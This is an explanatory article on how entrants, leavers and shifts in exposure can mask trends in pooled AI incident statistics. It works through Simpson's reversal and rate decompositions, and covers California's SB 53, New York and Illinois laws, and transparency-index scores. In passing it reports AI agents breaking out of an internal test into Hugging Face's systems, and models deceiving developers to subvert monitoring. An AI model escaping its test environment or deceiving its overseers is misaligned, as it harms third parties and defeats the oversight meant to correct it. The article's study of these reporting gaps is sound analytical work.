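# How changes in who reports can hide trends in pooled AI risk statistics

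## What are pooled AI risk statistics, and who publishes them?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems hold most of the evidence about how those systems fail. Governments and research bodies collect part of that evidence and often publish it as a total, average or percentage for the whole group of companies, without naming any of them. Readers can then follow the industry without seeing any one firm's records. But companies join the group, leave it, grow and revise what they report, and these changes move the combined figure, as does any real change in risk.

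Suppose developers A and B each run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) for 100,000 hours in a year. A, which has the more capable models, records 6 incidents and B records 2, for a combined rate of 4 per 100,000 hours. The next year, A records 8 incidents in the same number of hours and B again records 2. Developer C also joins the reporting scheme, with 2 incidents in 100,000 hours. The combined rate is now 12 incidents in 300,000 hours, which is still 4 per 100,000. Anyone who sees only this published rate will miss that A's incidents rose by a third.

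A *pooled statistic* is one figure (a count, average, rate or share) computed from several developers' data and published without the separate values. The *contributor set* is the group of developers whose data enter the figure in a given *round* (one edition of a repeated assessment). *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, measured here in hours of agent use, and is the denominator of a rate. Between the two rounds described above, the contributor set grew from two developers to three and exposure grew from 200,000 hours to 300,000, but the pooled statistic did not change.

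### The four common forms

Pooled figures on AI risk are usually a count of incidents, an average score, a rate per unit of exposure, or the number or share of firms that meet some condition. The trend in the invented data depends on which of these is used. The average uses each developer's incident rate as its score, and the condition in the last two rows is a rate above 5 incidents per 100,000 hours.

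| Pooled statistic (own arithmetic) | First round | Second round | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of incidents | 8 | 12 | up by half |
| Average of the developers' scores | 4 | 4 | flat |
| Incidents per 100,000 hours | 4 | 4 | flat |
| Number of developers above 5 | 1 | 1 | flat |
| Share of developers above 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | down |

Counts are the easiest to collect, but they grow with activity and as developers join. Of the 4 additional incidents in the second round, 2 came from C, which joined in that round. Two counts are comparable only if both rounds cover the same developers over periods of the same length and use the same definition of an incident. Even then, a reader has to know whether exposure changed.

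An average counts every developer equally, regardless of size. Averages from different periods can be compared if they cover the same developers and use the same test. A harder test, or a new developer with a low score, shifts the average even if nothing has changed at the existing developers.

Dividing incidents by activity to get a rate does not fully solve these two problems, because a pooled rate gives more weight to developers with more exposure. The pooled rate is total incidents divided by total hours, whereas the average in the table is the mean of the developers' separate rates. The two agree in the table only because A, B and C ran equal hours. If A had run 300,000 hours in the second round at its rate of 8 per 100,000, it would have recorded 24 incidents. The pooled rate would then have been 28 in 500,000 hours, or 5.6 per 100,000, while the average would still have been 4. Comparing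 two rates therefore requires a unit of exposure that every contributor measures in the same way, and knowledge of how the exposure is split between them. Such a unit is hard to define, because an hour in which an agent answers customers' questions and an hour in which it has free access to a company's servers both count as an hour of agent use but carry different risks.

Counts and shares of firms suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer has published a safety plan. Two rounds are comparable if the condition stays the same and the publisher states how many firms it counted. These figures don't reflect changes that happen entirely above or below the threshold. A was already above 5 in the first round, so its rise from 6 to 8 affects neither the count nor the share, and the share falls when C is added.

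### California's yearly report on critical safety incidents

The clearest legal example of pooled reporting is California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. According to Counsel Stack's copy of section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The section does not separately require the Office to publish the report. Under an earlier draft of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the Attorney General would have published a single yearly summary of both incident and whistleblower reports.

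No edition exists yet. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports, which showed no filing as of August 2026.

The act requires every "frontier developer" to report incidents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The phrase ordinarily means a developer whose models are among the most capable at the time, but a company can meet the act's definition and still be well behind the leaders. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, have further duties. Only they face the act's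 civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The act recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
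- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The term covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

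This is a high bar, and a serious event has already fallen below it. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, which leaves only the category on deception, and they doubt that the breach meets all of its elements. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A yearly count under SB 53 could therefore be zero in a year with several such breaches. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with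 the law, so a zero could also mean that companies had not reported incidents that met the threshold.

The lawsuit that California's Attorney General brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 shows how much the definition matters. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as replying that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Outsiders cannot check that claim from published figures, because no common count exists for the other laboratories.

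OpenAI has asked for a wider definition. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that the law require models to be monitored during training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. If the Legislature made such events reportable, the count would probably jump in the next round even if they happened no more often.

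### What the California report will leave out

The law requires the Office to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that other laws bar it from releasing. The individual reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so outsiders cannot request them to break the figures down by developer.

The Office's data has other gaps. A report of an incident must contain its date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. None of these measures exposure, so unless the Office asks for more, it will be able to publish a count but not a rate. The yearly report also covers incidents that the Office has *reviewed* since the previous edition, so an event from December may be counted in the following year's figure. The Office must review developers'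 reports. It may also review reports from members of the public, who can file through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but it need not. The count could therefore rise in a given year only because staff reviewed more of the public's reports. The act also doesn't define "anonymized and aggregated" or require the Office to state how many developers contributed.

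Changes in the law, as well as in business, can change who contributes. Each year from 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Governor of California (2025) described this at the signing as yearly advice on updates to the law, but the statute lists only those three terms, not "critical safety incident". The department's recommendations go to the Legislature and do not change the definitions by themselves.

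Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and raising it would both affect the count. If it stays the same while training runs grow, more developers will cross it and become contributors. If the Legislature raises it to keep the law aimed at the frontier, which is the stated purpose of the review, developers behind the leaders will drop out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of companies and the triage of incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

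A developer could also drop out of California's figures, even if its incidents continued as before, by following a federal standard instead. The Office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then complies with the state's to the extent that it does so, and the federal standard need not require any report to California.

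### New York, Illinois and other publishers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this design. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires an office within the Department of Financial Services to produce "anonymized and aggregated information" on critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2028, with the same exclusions as in California. Developers have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Those who take a federal route must send the office copies of their federal incident reports, so they can't drop out of state reporting as they can in California. The yearly report must also include any updates to the act that the office recommends. These aren't limited to particular definitions, so the office can propose changing what counts as an incident.

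The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, limits the law to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited universities there for their academic research. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, so New York will have a list of the large developers that should be among its contributors. SB 53 creates no equivalent list.

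Illinois follows a year later. Its SB 315 requires an annual public report with anonymized and aggregated information from 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way. One event could therefore appear in three state reports, and adding up their totals would count it three times.

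California will produce a second pooled figure, on whistleblowers. From 2027, the Attorney General must report each year on disclosures from employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. The figure will count disclosures, not incidents. The whistleblower chapter also defines these incidents more broadly, including theft of model weights that causes only property damage, which the reporting duty excludes. Outside the state laws, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, draws on several developers' models for its trends report.

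### Why publishers withhold the names

Pooling incident reports keeps sensitive details out of print. A detailed report can reveal trade secrets, such as an unreleased model or the workings of a company's monitoring, and can show attackers a weakness that nobody has yet repaired. California's legislators gave the security reason in their act, writing that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Pooling can also encourage candour. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few try to serve both learning and punishment, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for anonymised,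 aggregated reports, which let a government learn without penalising a firm for looking for problems. This argument is weaker in California than in a voluntary scheme, because reporting there is compulsory, the Office can pass a developer's report on to other authorities, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to file. Anonymity in the yearly report protects a developer from little except publicity. With so few firms above the threshold, readers may still be able to identify the developer, a risk that statistical agencies address with rules against publishing figures that identify a contributor. Anonymity probably matters most in borderline cases, where the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the definition.

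## How can every developer's risk rise while the pooled rate falls?

A pooled incident rate can fall even when every developer's own rate rises, the same developers contribute data, and none of them changes what it reports. This happens when enough of the total agent use shifts to developers with low rates.

The algebra is short. A developer's *weight* is its share of total exposure, so a developer that runs a fifth of all agent-hours has a weight of 0.2, and the weights of all contributors add up to 1. Multiply each developer's weight by its own incident rate, add the results, and the sum is the pooled rate:

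R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wᵢrᵢ

R is the pooled rate, and wᵢ and rᵢ are developer i's weight and rate. Adding up wᵢrᵢ across developers gives the same answer as dividing all incidents by all hours, because each wᵢrᵢ equals developer i's incidents divided by all developers' hours.

Take a new invented example, in which the same two firms report in both rounds. Rates are per million agent-hours.

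| Own arithmetic | Round 1 hours | Round 1 incidents | Round 1 rate | Round 2 hours | Round 2 incidents | Round 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 million | 100 | 10 | 10 million | 130 | 13 |
| Firm B | 10 million | 20 | 2 | 40 million | 120 | 3 |
| Pooled | 20 million | 120 | 6 | 50 million | 250 | 5 |

In round 1 each firm has a weight of 0.5, and the pooled rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. By round 2 firm B runs four times as many hours as before. The weights are now 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the pooled rate is 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5. A's rate rose by 30% and B's by 50%, but the pooled rate fell by 17%.

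The figure of 5 is correct. Incidents more than doubled, but hours of agent use grew faster, so the average hour produced fewer incidents in round 2. It would be wrong to conclude that the developers had become safer, because neither had. When a pooled figure moves one way while every developer's own figure moves the other, the result is called a *Simpson's reversal*, after the statistician Edward Simpson.

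### Splitting the change into two parts

The fall from 6 to 5 combines two movements in opposite directions, and a little algebra separates them. Write wᵢ′ and rᵢ′ for the weights and rates in round 2. Then ask what the pooled rate would have been with the new rates and the old weights, which is Σ wᵢrᵢ′. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives:

R′ − R = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ′ − rᵢ) + Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)rᵢ′

The sum on the left of the plus sign is the change within firms. The sum on the right is the *composition effect*, the part of the change that comes from who contributes and with what weight. With the numbers from the table:

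- within firms: 0.5 × (13 − 10) + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = +2
- composition effect: (0.2 − 0.5) × 13 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 3 = −3

If the firms had kept their round 1 shares of hours, the pooled rate would have risen from 6 to 8. Because hours shifted towards B, it fell to 5 instead.

The size of each part depends on which weights are used. The calculation above measures the change within firms using round 1 weights, but round 2 weights or the average of the two would work equally well.

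| Weights for the change within firms (own arithmetic) | Within firms | Composition effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Average of both rounds | +1.7 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Round 2 | +1.4 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

The parts differ because A's rate rose more and its share shrank, so later weights count that rise less. All three versions show that rates rose within the firms and that the shift in weights more than offset the rise. A publisher that reports such a split should say which weights it used and keep using them, since otherwise a change in method could alter the reported change within firms.

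Demographers have split rates in this way since the 1950s. Oaxaca and Sierminska trace the method to Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 paper, *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. Death rates are the classic application. A country with many old people can have a higher overall death rate than a younger country even if its people are less likely to die at every age. Kitagawa's method shows how much of the gap comes from death rates at each age and how much comes from the age structure. The version usually taught under her name uses averages, as in the middle row of the table. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993) is a user's manual on such methods, produced for the US Census Bureau.

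Insurers have a problem even closer to that of incident rates, because they track claims per unit of exposure across classes of customer. *A Note on Decomposing the Difference of Two Ratios*, from the actuarial literature, splits a change in that ratio into one component for the changed mix of classes and another for the change with the mix held constant. It also tests whether each component differs from zero by more than chance would explain. AI incident data would need such a test too, because the split treats every rate as exact, and a firm could easily go from 6 incidents to 8 in the same number of hours by chance alone.

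A firm's own rate is also an average over different kinds of use, so the same problem can occur within a single firm. Suppose in round 1 firm B's agents spend 90% of their hours answering customers, at 1 incident per million hours, and 10% working on servers, at 11 per million. B's overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. If the share of server work doubles to 20%, B's rate rises to 3, as in the example, although neither kind of work has become more dangerous. B's systems do cause more incidents per hour than before, but only because the agents' mix of work has changed. A split by firm alone would record this as a change within B, without showing the cause.

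### Why fixed weights rule out a reversal

If no firm's weight changes between rounds, a Simpson's reversal cannot happen. The proof takes two steps. With wᵢ′ = wᵢ for every firm, every term of the composition effect is zero, which leaves:

R′ − R = Σ wᵢ(rᵢ′ − rᵢ)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the firms' own changes. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers being averaged. If the firms' changes range from a rise of 1 to a rise of 3, the pooled rate must rise by between 1 and 3. So if every firm's rate rises, the pooled rate rises too, regardless of how many firms there are or how much they differ in size.

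The condition concerns each firm's share of hours, not the total. If A and B had both quadrupled their hours, the weights would have stayed at 0.5 and the pooled rate would have risen to 8. When firms grow at different speeds, a statistician can remove the effect of changing shares by holding the weights fixed in the calculation. Demographers call this standardisation, and the 8 is the round 2 rate standardised to round 1 weights.

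Even with fixed weights, a rise at one firm can cancel a fall at another. If A's rate had gone from 10 to 11 and B's from 2 to 1, the pooled rate at equal weights would have stayed at 6. This isn't a reversal, because the firms moved in different directions, but the pooled figure would still hide A's rise from a reader who cares mostly about A.

### What a reversal needs

With two firms the composition effect simplifies to the change in A's weight times the gap between the two later rates. In the example this is −0.3 × (13 − 3) = −3. For the pooled rate to fall while both firms' rates rise, three things must therefore hold:

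- the firms' rates differ in the later round;
- exposure shifts towards the firm with the lower rate;
- the shift times the gap is larger than the rise within firms.

With more than two firms, the pooled rate still falls only if the composition effect is negative and larger in size than the rise within firms. In the example, the rise within firms is 2 and the gap is 10, so A's weight has to drop by more than 0.2. If A's hours stay at 10 million, this happens once B passes about 23.3 million hours, or 2.3 times its round 1 total. The next table varies only B's growth.

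| B's hours in round 2 (own arithmetic) | A's weight | Pooled rate in round 2 | Change from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.50 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| 15 million | 0.40 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| 20 million | 0.33 | 6.3 | +0.3 |
| 23.3 million | 0.30 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 30 million | 0.25 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 40 million | 0.20 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

A reversal is impossible if even the safest firm's later rate is above the earlier pooled rate, because a pooled rate is an average and cannot fall below the lowest contributor's rate. Had B's rate gone from 2 to 7, for instance, the pooled rate would have risen from 6 to at least 7 no matter how many hours B ran. For the same reason, a reversal is hard to produce when firms start with similar rates. If A had begun at 10 and B at 9, with equal hours, and both had risen by 1, the pooled rate would have gone from 9.5 to at least 10, however the hours were later split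 between them.

A full reversal takes fairly special circumstances. The more common result is a trend in the right direction that is too small, because any shift of exposure towards a firm with a lower rate reduces the pooled rise. In the table, B only has to grow by half, from 10 to 15 million hours, for that rise to shrink from 2 to 1. This milder distortion may do more harm in practice, because a reader who sees the pooled rate go from 6 to 7 has no reason to suspect that it would have reached 8 if the firms' shares of exposure had stayed constant.

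If exposure shifts towards a firm with a high rate, the pooled rate can instead exaggerate a rise or show one when no firm's rate has risen. If the two-firm example ran in reverse, from round 2 to round 1, both firms would improve but the pooled rate would rise from 5 to 6. A rise in the pooled rate therefore doesn't prove that developers have become more dangerous, just as a fall doesn't prove that they have become safer.

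### Where the idea came from

Statisticians described the paradox before it had its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces the earliest descriptions to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. Yule's paper, *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*, gives an example about inheritance. Suppose half of all fathers and half of all sons have some trait, but only a tenth of mothers and of daughters do. Suppose also that sons are no more likely to have the trait if their fathers do, and that the same holds for daughters and mothers. Mix the father-son and mother-daughter records in equal numbers. Of the children whose parent has the trait, 43% have it too, compared with 30% of all children. The trait looks heritable in the mixed records because parents with the trait are mostly fathers, and fathers are paired only with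 sons, who have the trait more often than daughters. Yule called the association "illusory".

If doctors give a new antitoxin mostly to men, and women die of the disease more often, the drug will look effective even if it does nothing. To prevent this, Yule advised treating the same proportion of patients of each sex, which fixes the weights in advance. Someone running a trial can do this, but a government that collects incident reports cannot tell companies how much business to do, so it can fix the weights only in its calculations.

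*The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) describes a case in which pooling makes a real association vanish. In its invented medical data, 8 of 13 treated men survive (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated men (57%). Treated women also do better, with 12 of 27 surviving (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated women (40%). Yet when the sexes are combined, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive. The difference disappears because most of the treated patients are women, who survive less often than men whether treated or not.

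Simpson also worked out when the combined table shows the same strength of association as the separate ones. He measured association by comparing odds, and assumed that it was equally strong in each group. The combined table then shows the same strength only if the grouping it leaves out is unrelated to one of the two things compared, within each class of the other. For firms and rounds, this is close to the conditions above. Pooling does no damage if the firms have equal rates within each round, or if the mix of firms stays the same. His paper also presents the same numbers as a pack of cards that a baby has played with, and in that case the combined table gives the sensible answer. We therefore can't tell from the figures alone whether to base a decision on the pooled or the separate results.

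Pooling creates an association in Yule's example and removes one in Simpson's, but neither example is a reversal. The mathematician Colin Blyth, who named the paradox after Simpson in 1972, defined it by a stronger result, in which a comparison goes one way in the whole population but goes the other way, or is level, in each of its two parts. He also studied how extreme the inequalities can become.

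### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel recalled in a Wall Street Journal interview that an associate dean feared a lawsuit. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) uses that interview to correct the popular story that somebody sued. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published in *Science* in 1975, deliberately begins with the naive analysis to show where it goes wrong.

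The data covered 12,763 applications to 101 departments and programmes, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. If men and women had had the same chance of admission across the campus, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance. Departments make most of the admissions decisions, so the next step was to find the ones responsible. Sixteen had no women applicants or had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

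The shortfall in women admitted was a composition effect, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. For example, women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of those to mechanical engineering. The study illustrates the effect with two invented departments that each admit men and women at the same rate. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and 200 female applicants, and "social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and 450 women. Together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women (own arithmetic).

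Bickel and colleagues then pooled the data in a way that accounted for differences in admission rates between departments. They multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. Berkeley admitted 1,493, so the shortfall of 277 became a surplus of 60, which would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The same calculation for the four previous years gave differences of +24, −4, +25 and +7, all well within the range of chance.

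Fixed weights lead to a similar conclusion. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from the 1998 edition of the textbook *Statistics* by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, averages admission rates across six of the departments, weighting each by its total number of applicants and using the same weights for both sexes. The weighted average is 39% for men and 43% for women. Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a lower rate in two. Berkeley is the standard illustration of Simpson's paradox, but it isn't a Simpson's reversal in the strict sense, which would require every department to go against the campus figure.

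The two sexes in the study correspond to the two rounds, departments to firms, applications to agent-hours, and admissions to incidents. Women's applications were concentrated in departments with low admission rates, just as round 2 hours were concentrated in the firm with the low incident rate.

A comparison over time is harder in some ways. Berkeley's men and women applied to the same departments in the same year, whereas a firm can release new models between two rounds, and firms can join or leave. Berkeley also had about a hundred departments, while a pooled AI statistic may cover only a handful of firms, so one firm's growth can move the whole figure. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that male and female applicants to a given field were equally qualified, and anyone comparing rounds has to assume that an hour of agent use involves similar work in both.

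The consequences of trusting the pooled figure also differ. At Berkeley, the figure suggested discrimination that the departments' records did not support, and the study warned that federal agencies relying on it would have felt justified in withholding research money. In the two-firm example, the pooled figure is reassuring, but neither firm's record justifies that reassurance. People are more likely to investigate an alarming figure, as they did at Berkeley, than a reassuring one.

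Bickel and colleagues pointed out that even their improved pooled measure of bias at Berkeley would read zero if one department favoured men and another favoured women by the same amount. But when 85 departments are examined separately, a few will look suspicious by luck. In a single fair department, chance would produce a result as extreme as the strongest apparent bias against women only 69 times in 100,000. The probability that at least one of 85 fair departments would look that bad was about 57 in 1,000. Small departments gave almost no usable evidence either way, and the same would be true of firms that record only a few incidents.

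The investigators could find the source of the gap because they had application and admission counts for every department. The campus totals alone, 44% and 35%, are equally consistent with widespread discrimination and with none. Similarly, a reader who has only the pooled incident rates of 6 and 5 cannot tell whether both firms improved or both got worse.

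## How much of a change comes from developers joining and leaving?

The split in the previous section works only if the same firms report in both rounds. The set of firms behind a pooled AI statistic will seldom stay the same for long. *Continuing firms* are developers that report in both rounds, *entrants* report only in the later one, and *leavers* report only in the earlier one. Entrants have no earlier rate and leavers have no later rate, so we can't measure how either group's rate changed, but both groups can move the pooled figure.

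### How large must an entrant be to hide a rise?

Suppose the combined rate of the continuing firms goes up from r₁ to r₂, nobody leaves, and entrants arrive with a rate of e. If the entrants run a share s of all agent-hours in the later round, the pooled rate in that round is:

(1 − s)r₂ + se

The trend looks flat when this equals r₁. Solving for s gives the *masking share*, the share of exposure at which entrants exactly hide the rise:

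s = (r₂ − r₁) / (r₂ − e)

The masking share is the share of later-round hours at which an entrant hides the whole rise in the continuing firms' rate. It equals that rise divided by the gap between the continuing firms' later rate and the entrant's rate. For example, if continuing firms go from 10 to 14 incidents per million agent-hours and an entrant has a rate of 2, the masking share is 4/12, or one third. If the continuing firms run 20 million hours in the later round, they record 280 incidents, and an entrant with 10 million hours adds 20. The pooled rate is then 300 incidents in 30 million hours, or 10 per million, the same as before. An entrant with a sixth of the hours would hide half of the rise, and the pooled rate would go to 12.

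Developer C, which joined A and B in the first example, also had exactly its masking share. The combined rate of A and B rose from 4 to 5 per 100,000 hours, while C had a rate of 2 and ran a third of the total hours.

The next table gives the masking share for other cases. The continuing firms always start at 10.

| Continuing firms' later rate (own arithmetic) | Entrant's rate 0 | Entrant's rate 2 | Entrant's rate 5 | Entrant's rate 8 |
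|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 14 | 29% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 83% |

Small rises are easy to hide. An entrant with a rate of 2 and a ninth of the hours can hide a rise of 10%. To hide a doubling, an entrant with the same rate would need more hours than all the existing firms combined, which is unlikely for a start-up but possible for a large technology company that begins to report. An entrant whose rate is r₁ or higher cannot hide the whole rise, however many hours it runs.

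These shares apply to a pooled rate. In a simple average of developers' rates, the share is the number of entrants divided by the number of contributors, however small the entrants are. If the average for four continuing firms rises from 10 to 14, two tiny entrants with a rate of 2 each bring the overall average back to 10. Newcomers can therefore shift an average over a handful of developers more easily than a rate weighted by exposure.

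Leavers can hide a rise as well. If leavers had a rate of x and a share t of the earlier round's exposure, and nobody joins, the pooled rate stays flat when:

t = (r₂ − r₁) / (x − r₁)

A leaver with a rate of 30 can hide the same rise from 10 to 14 if it accounted for a fifth of the earlier hours, and one with a rate of 50 can do so with a tenth. An entrant's rate can't be lower than zero, so an entrant needs at least 29% of the later hours to hide this rise. A leaver's rate has no comparable limit, so the departure of one small developer with a very high rate could hide a large rise among the others.

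### Splitting a change into three parts

When firms both join and leave, we need a way to measure the effect of each. Economists have the same problem with productivity. An industry's productivity is a weighted average over its firms, and it can rise because existing firms improve or because strong firms open and weak ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the change into three parts. With the symbols used above, and R and R′ for the pooled rates in the two rounds, their formula is:

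R′ − R = (r₂ − r₁) + s(e − r₂) + t(r₁ − x)

The first term, r₂ − r₁, is the change in the continuing firms' combined rate. The pooled rate would have changed by this amount if no firm had joined or left.

The second term, the contribution of entrants, is their share of exposure multiplied by the gap between their rate and that of the continuing firms in the same round. Entrants pull the pooled rate down if they are safer than the continuing firms in that round, even if they are more dangerous than those firms used to be.

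The third term is the same calculation for leavers, using the earlier round. If the leavers had a higher rate than the continuing firms, the term is negative, because their departure lowers the pooled rate.

Each round's pooled rate equals the continuing firms' rate plus a correction for the other firms. The pooled rate is r₂ + s(e − r₂) in the later round and r₁ + t(x − r₁) in the earlier round. Subtracting the earlier rate from the later one gives the formula's three terms.

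Suppose continuing firms go from 10 to 14 once more. A leaver with a rate of 18 ran a quarter of the hours in the earlier round, and an entrant with a rate of 2 runs a quarter in the later one. The pooled rate falls from 12 to 11. The split (own arithmetic) is:

- continuing firms: 14 − 10 = +4
- entrants: 0.25 × (2 − 14) = −3
- leavers: 0.25 × (10 − 18) = −2

The first term can still include a composition effect, because continuing firms grow at different speeds. Melitz and Polanec therefore split it into the change in the simple average of the firms' values and a remainder that depends on whether firms with high values have large shares. In the previous section's two-firm example, these are +2 and −3. They match the split with first-round weights because A and B started with equal hours.

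Earlier methods compared all three groups with a single reference level. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's method, for example, uses the pooled figure from the earlier round. Melitz and Polanec argue that this biases the result. Suppose every developer has an incident rate of 10 in the earlier round and 14 in the later one, and one developer with a quarter of the hours leaves while another of the same size joins. Entry and exit make no difference to the pooled rate. But measured against the old level of 10, the entrant appears to have added 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, and the continuing developers only 3 of the 4 points. Comparing the entrant with the other developers in its own round correctly gives a contribution of zero.

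Productivity in Slovenian manufacturing grew by 40 to 50% from 1995 to 2000. Melitz and Polanec found that the bias from firms entering and exiting accounted for up to 10 percentage points of that growth.

### A test on published scores

Applying the formula requires separate figures for the three groups, which publishers of pooled AI statistics generally do not publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an exception. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on how much they disclose. The researchers check 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data or evaluates risks before release, and publish every company's score as well as the mean. Unlike with an incident rate, a higher score is better.

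*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers, with a mean of 57.9. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13, with a mean of 40.7, a drop of 17.2 points. Nine companies appear in both rounds. The averages and some of the 2024 scores in the table are our own calculations from the published scores and changes.

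| Continuing firm | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The four entrants scored far lower. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. Their average is 21.5. The five leavers were Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. The partnership had the highest score of 2024, 85, and Adept had the lowest, 33. Subtracting the nine continuing firms' points from the 2024 total and dividing by five gives the leavers an average of 62.6.

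Each company counts equally in the mean, so the shares in the formula are 4 of 13 for the entrants and 5 of 14 for the leavers.

| Source of the change (own arithmetic) | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Nine continuing firms | 49.2 − 55.3 | −6.1 |
| Four entrants | 4/13 × (21.5 − 49.2) | −8.5 |
| Five leavers | 5/14 × (55.3 − 62.6) | −2.6 |
| Whole change | 40.7 − 57.9 | −17.2 |

About a third of the drop came from companies scored in both years. Half came from adding four companies with low scores, and the rest came from losing five that had scored higher on average than the companies that stayed.

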